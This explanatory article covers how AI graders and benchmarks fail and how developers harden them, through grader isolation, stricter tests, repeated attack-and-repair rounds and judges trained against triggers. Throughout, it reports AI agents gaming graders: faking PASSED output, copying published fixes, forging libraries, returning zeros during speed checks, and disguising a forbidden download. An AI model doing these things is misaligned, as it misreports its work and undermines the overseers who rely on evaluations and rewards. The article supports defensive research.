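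Adding more checkers doesn't help confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an unsigned explainer, goes through the roughly twenty lines that state what Alpöge's release proves. Some of them state results about a wider family of functions, in wording that doesn't come from Mathlib. These lines correctly use "less than" in two places where "less than or equal to" would make the statement false by including genuine zeros off the critical line. Only a person who knows the mathematics can confirm that these lines express what mathematicians mean.

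A mistake of that kind would have made the theorem impossible to prove, but other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. For example, Lean would accept a short proof that every even number greater than 2 and less than 2 is the sum of two primes. No such number exists, so the theorem is true only because it covers no cases. Without the words "and less than 2", it would be Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem from 1742.

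Errors like these are common in benchmarks for testing AI systems on formal proofs. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. A program could confirm the defect in 398 of these cases, such as a theorem that has a counterexample or is only vacuously true. The total number of real defects is uncertain because a person must judge the other warnings, and automatic checks can't detect some translation errors. The defects both raised and lowered the scores of the systems tested.

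The Riemann hypothesis had a better statement because it was a single statement that experts had examined closely. A benchmark may have hundreds of statements, each read by few people. Having a model write them saves work but moves errors into the statements, where Lean can't detect them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that translates a model's answers into Lean and accepts those it can prove. Of the accepted answers, 84.5% were correct.

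## Can a weak grader be repaired?

Developers can repair a grader by moving it out of the policy's reach, giving it stricter tests, retraining it, or using a more trusted grader for some of the verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers have tested almost all of these repairs against only one kind of error, and only seven studies in their survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training. The re-rendered robot reward also corrects only one kind of error, which is credit for moving the wrong object.

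### Keeping the agent away from the grader

The original SWE-bench Pro harness ran its tests on the machine the agent had just used. It restored the test files but not other programs, so an agent could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED". *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that closes this gap. It saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch in a fresh container (a sealed copy of the task's original software environment) and runs the tests there, so anything the agent changed outside the patch is lost. While the agent works, it can connect only to the server that runs its model, and the stored project history no longer contains the fix.

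Agents had been using these holes. One leading model copied the published fix word for word on 351 tasks that it solved, and only 237 of those tasks still passed after the researchers blocked GitHub. Some agents that couldn't download a missing software library wrote a fake one. Tests passed with the fake library on the agent's own machine but failed in the fresh container, because the library wasn't part of the patch. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that hardening the graders in Thaman's benchmark cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of solved tasks.

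However, a fresh container still receives everything inside the patch. Wang and colleagues describe an exploit for SWE-bench Verified that uses a nine-line settings file, which the testing software loads automatically, to turn every reported result into a pass. The software would load this file in a fresh container too, unless the harness removed it first. Dan and colleagues therefore also search the patches for forged libraries. Isolation also doesn't stop a model from remembering a published fix.

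Isolation also doesn't strengthen weak tests. In one task, the agent had to add a cache, but the tests covered only failure cases, so a cache that stored and returned nothing passed. An honest but careless agent could submit that code without tampering with anything.

### Writing stricter tests

Language models can quickly write tests to strengthen a weak test suite, but the new tests may be wrong. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches from his audit of SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) rejected it, so a grader that included any of them would reject correct work. Some had a wrong import path, and others required the opposite of what the software's documentation says.

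Running each new test on the reference solution catches these mistakes, but a test that passes this check may still fail to block any wrong patch. Rajan used an LLM judge to decide whether each surviving test would block the wrong patch it was meant to catch. Running the tests gave a conclusive answer for 42 of the judge's positive verdicts, and 16 of those (38%) were wrong because the wrong patch passed. In a run without the reference check, the judge classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The paper's first version relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired, a figure that Gupta and Joshi still cite.

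A new test should therefore count only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong fix fails it when both are executed. Using that rule, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each test blocks one known wrong fix, but a different wrong fix may still pass.

Tests that pass the reference solution can also reject valid solutions that work differently. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this with variants of the reference solution. Three models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the original. If an equivalent variant failed, the system loosened the tests, and if a faulty variant passed, it added a test. The researchers still had to revise or remove tests tied to the reference solution on 53 of the 500 tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure counts tasks with an unfair test, so it doesn't measure the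 share of valid patches the tests would have rejected.

Wu and colleagues also cite a benchmark, SWEPatchTest, that checks model-written tests against large pools of patches. The best set-up wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference solution in 59.3% of tasks. The tests also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong in only 9.2% of tasks. The labels came from the benchmarks' official graders, which are sometimes wrong.

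### Rejecting wrong work without rejecting valid work

A new test that every submission must pass can only shrink the set of accepted submissions. The false-positive rate *f* and the true-positive rate *t* can each fall or stay the same, but neither can rise. Suppose a developer has three versions of a test suite:

| Tests | Correct work accepted (*t*) | Wrong work accepted (*f*) | *J* = *t* − *f* | *t*/*f* |
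|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 20% | 0.78 | 4.9 |
| Stricter | 88% | 5% | 0.83 | 17.6 |
| Strictest | 70% | 2% | 0.68 | 35 |

The best suite depends on the use. The strictest suite gives the cleanest set of training examples when selecting from a large pool, because it has the highest *t*/*f*. The middle suite gives the strongest signal for reinforcement learning when errors are random. If the policy can learn to produce the remaining false positives, *J* measured before training is a poor guide, and a stricter suite may be worth using even though it rejects some correct answers. For a published score, the strictest suite would understate every system's performance.

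Extra tests can also slow the search for a fix if they run during it. In an older experiment on small programs, described by Wu and colleagues, larger test suites reduced the number of fixes that passed the tests without being correct. But they could also reduce the number of correct fixes found within a time limit, because running the tests left less time to try other fixes.

Dan and colleagues avoided most of these problems by hardly ever adding tests. Their engineers corrected task descriptions and grading software, and discarded tasks with faulty tests. To check a corrected description, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote code from the description alone, and that code had to pass the tests. This is a good way to avoid rejecting valid work. Of the 480 tasks they repaired or discarded, 403 had faults that mainly make correct work fail. Only 34 had tests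 that checked too little, and the engineers discarded 33 of those.

Rajan could still hack 23 of 100 sampled tasks after this repair. One task required code that rewrites database queries, but his hack looked up the 16 tested queries in a table. Another required a security option that blocks untrusted arguments, but his hack rejected only the two arguments in the tests. For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan then wrote a test that the reference solution passes and the hack fails. He also had passing patches for another 35 tasks but couldn't tell whether they were correct, so the true share of hackable tasks is probably above 23%.

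### Attacking and repairing in rounds

Blocking one exploit often leaves others open, so a developer has to attack the grader again after each repair. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this. Their system first isolates the grader. It runs the reference solution in a throwaway container, notes which files change, and uses this to list the files that a solution has to deliver. Only the listed files go to the separate container where the grader runs. Then up to 15 rounds follow:

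1. A model, the hacker, reads the grader's source code and gets three tries to earn full reward without doing the task. Another model checks whether a successful attempt was really a hack.
2. A fixer model examines the hack, along with known good solutions, and changes the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files.
3. A reviewer model rejects the repair if it removes important checks or changes what the task demands.
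4. Every stored good solution must still pass.
5. A fresh model that has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution must solve the task from the original instructions.

If a repair fails any of the last three steps, the fixer learns why and can try again. The final step matters because the stored solutions don't cover every valid approach. In a task to write an image classifier, one repair accepted all 11 stored solutions, but it had removed from the list a file that a fresh solution needed. The fixer put the file back and kept the new checks.

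GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, hacked and fixed the graders for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Zeng and colleagues then tested the repaired graders with stronger models that had not taken part in the repair. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded, with three attempts per task.

| What Opus 5 was asked to do | Original grader | After isolation | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
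| Hack, with no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Hack, with eight published tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Hack, with the grader's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

With isolation alone, Opus 5 did better without the published tricks than with them. Most of those tricks replace a program that the grader is about to run, which no longer works once the grader runs elsewhere. But isolation barely helped against an attacker that could read the source code. Even after all the rounds, such an attacker succeeded more than half the time.

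Access to the source code was also important for the hacker inside the loop. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the code from that hacker, Opus 5, which could still see it, succeeded in 91.2% of attempts after the repairs. The strong attacker's advantage seems to come partly from where it searches, and a weaker model that can search the same places finds many of the same flaws.

The checks on each repair made the graders slightly easier to hack but much less likely to reject honest work. Without the checks, Opus 5's unaided attacks succeeded in only 7.5% of attempts, but its honest success rate fell to 71.2%. A developer who measured only attack success would have picked the version without the checks.

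One task from KernelBench, a set of graphics-processor programs that must be correct and fast, shows why a single repair is rarely enough. The program had to average a large table of numbers. The first hack overwrote the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros. After the fixer blocked that, the hacker read the saved answers and returned them, and then altered the reference program. Next, it computed correct results when the grader checked them but returned zeros when the grader measured speed. When the fixer made the grader check every timed result too, the hacker computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because each timed run had the same input. The fifth repair supplied new input for every run, and the hacker's next three attempts failed.

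Wang and colleagues ran a similar loop on whole benchmarks. BenchJack wrote an exploit, a coding agent patched the benchmark, and BenchJack attacked again. The first patches stopped nearly all the original exploits on ten benchmarks, but new exploits quickly replaced them, and only four benchmarks ended with less than half their original share of hackable tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues blame designs in which the agent and the grader share an environment, which a patch to the code can't undo. Similarly, when Zeng and colleagues ran only the rounds of repair on Terminal-Bench, without isolation, the published tricks still worked in 82.0% of attempts.

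After three rounds, the share of hackable tasks on the four benchmarks with better designs had fallen from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could find no more exploits in those two, but a coding agent had patched their graders specifically against BenchJack, so this is weaker evidence than a test with a new attacker.

### Training a judge to resist triggers

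An LLM judge has to read the text it grades, so developers can't isolate it from triggers, but they can train it to reject them. Li and colleagues built 10,000 training examples for each judge. Half were correct answers in messy formats, which the judge should accept. The rest included realistic wrong answers and triggers the researchers had found in their own search.

The choice of training triggers made a large difference for Omni-Judge, the specialised judge for mathematics. Before training, triggers found on other models fooled it 30.4% of the time. The rate was 32.3% after training on an ordinary sample of triggers, but 10.0% after training on a sample balanced across nine types. The balanced judge's rate was 12.3% on 3,954 triggers from a later search, so the training apparently generalised to new triggers, though the judge still accepted some of them.

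Li and colleagues also tested a hardened judge as a training reward, using Qwen3-30B. Of the 20 runs with the ordinary judge, 8 had collapsed, compared with none of the 20 with the hardened judge. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 20 runs without a collapse are still compatible with a collapse rate of up to about 14%. Gupta and Joshi report that a fresh search against the hardened judges still found triggers with false-positive rates from 8.75% to 31%. The policies hadn't found these triggers in the runs so far, but a more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might.

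Zhao and colleagues, who discovered that judges accept near-empty answers, used a simpler method that needs no search. They cut answers short, labelled the fragments as wrong and trained a judge on them. This reduced its acceptance rate for near-empty answers to 0.1%. When Li and colleagues attacked this judge with triggers found on other models, at least one trigger worked on 2.3% to 9.6% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The judge therefore resisted triggers it had never trained on fairly well. However, Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fixed answers, so it's unclear whether it would prevent a collapse in training.

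Combining several judges has the least evidence behind it. The judges can share errors, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either simple votes or CARE in reinforcement learning.

### Occasional access to a trusted grader

If the everyday grader can't be trusted, a better one can give some of the verdicts. Egashira and colleagues had a perfect grader for their arithmetic tasks, so they could test how often training needs it. Gupta and Joshi report that when the perfect grader was used on every tenth training step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

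The average reward helps explain the difference. If the perfect grader grades every tenth step, a wrong answer with the trigger still earns 0.9 on average, almost as much as a correct answer. If it grades every second step, the average is 0.5, the same as for a trigger that works half the time, and the models in that study didn't exploit such a trigger. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger, so the problem could return if training switched back to the faulty grader.

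A training run with a million verdicts would need between 100,000 and 500,000 of them from the trusted grader, which is too many for doctors or engineers to provide. The method makes more sense when the trusted grader is a slow program, such as a very large test suite.

Developers can save effort by seeking a second opinion only on certain verdicts. TinyV, which Gupta and Joshi describe, sends only the answers that a rule checker rejects to a small model. This improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. But a second opinion on rejections can only add acceptances, so it corrects false negatives and may create new false positives. The TinyV paper does not report the rate of these new false positives. To catch exploitable errors, the second opinion would have to cover accepted answers.

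Another option is to leave the grader unchanged and correct the training signal for its known error rates. One such method, also in the survey, raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats. It failed when wrong entries in the answer key matched the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Nobody has tested it on exploitable false positives, and it would probably do badly because the error rates change as the policy learns to trigger them.

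### Does repair ever finish?

Automatic repair is cheap enough to repeat. The full repair loop by Zeng and colleagues cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, not counting some of the reviewing and judging. Yu and colleagues reported a cost of $4.98 for each task whose tests they strengthened. Human work is more expensive. For SWE-bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that automatic audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. Developers can save money by repairing the worst tests first. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's study of short Python tasks, repairing the 18 weakest test suites removed about half of the false positives that came from wrong code.

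More rounds of repair help, but with diminishing returns. In the first five rounds on Terminal-Bench, the success rate of Opus 5's unaided attacks fell from 30.1% to 13.1%. Ten more rounds lowered it by one percentage point. When Opus 5 had the source code, its success rate fell from 96.1% to 72.9% in the first five rounds and to 63.1% by the fifteenth, so repair was still making progress when the rounds ended.

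The remaining holes are concentrated in a few tasks. If an unaided attempt had the same 12.1% chance of breaking every task, three attempts per task would break 32% of the tasks, but Opus 5 broke only 17.6%. A developer could therefore remove much of the remaining risk by dropping the tasks that keep getting broken, as Dan and colleagues did with tasks whose tests were too weak.

A policy in training usually can't read the grader's source code, but it gets many thousands of attempts and learns from every reward. This makes it different from both kinds of attacker that Zeng and colleagues tested. They haven't yet trained a policy on the repaired tasks, so the 12.1% can't be used to predict how often a policy would learn to cheat.

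A grader can sometimes be repaired until a given attacker finds no more exploits, as happened with BenchJack on WebArena and OSWorld. A stronger attacker can still succeed. After GPT-5.6 Terra had hacked and repaired KernelBench, Opus 5, given the source code, still hacked it in 81.1% of attempts. Patches that block particular tricks are the most likely to need redoing when a better model arrives. Isolation should last longer because it blocks whole groups of tricks at once, but agents try to get around it too. In one run on SWE-bench Pro V2, Gemini disguised a forbidden download as traffic to the server that runs its model, and the network block stopped it.
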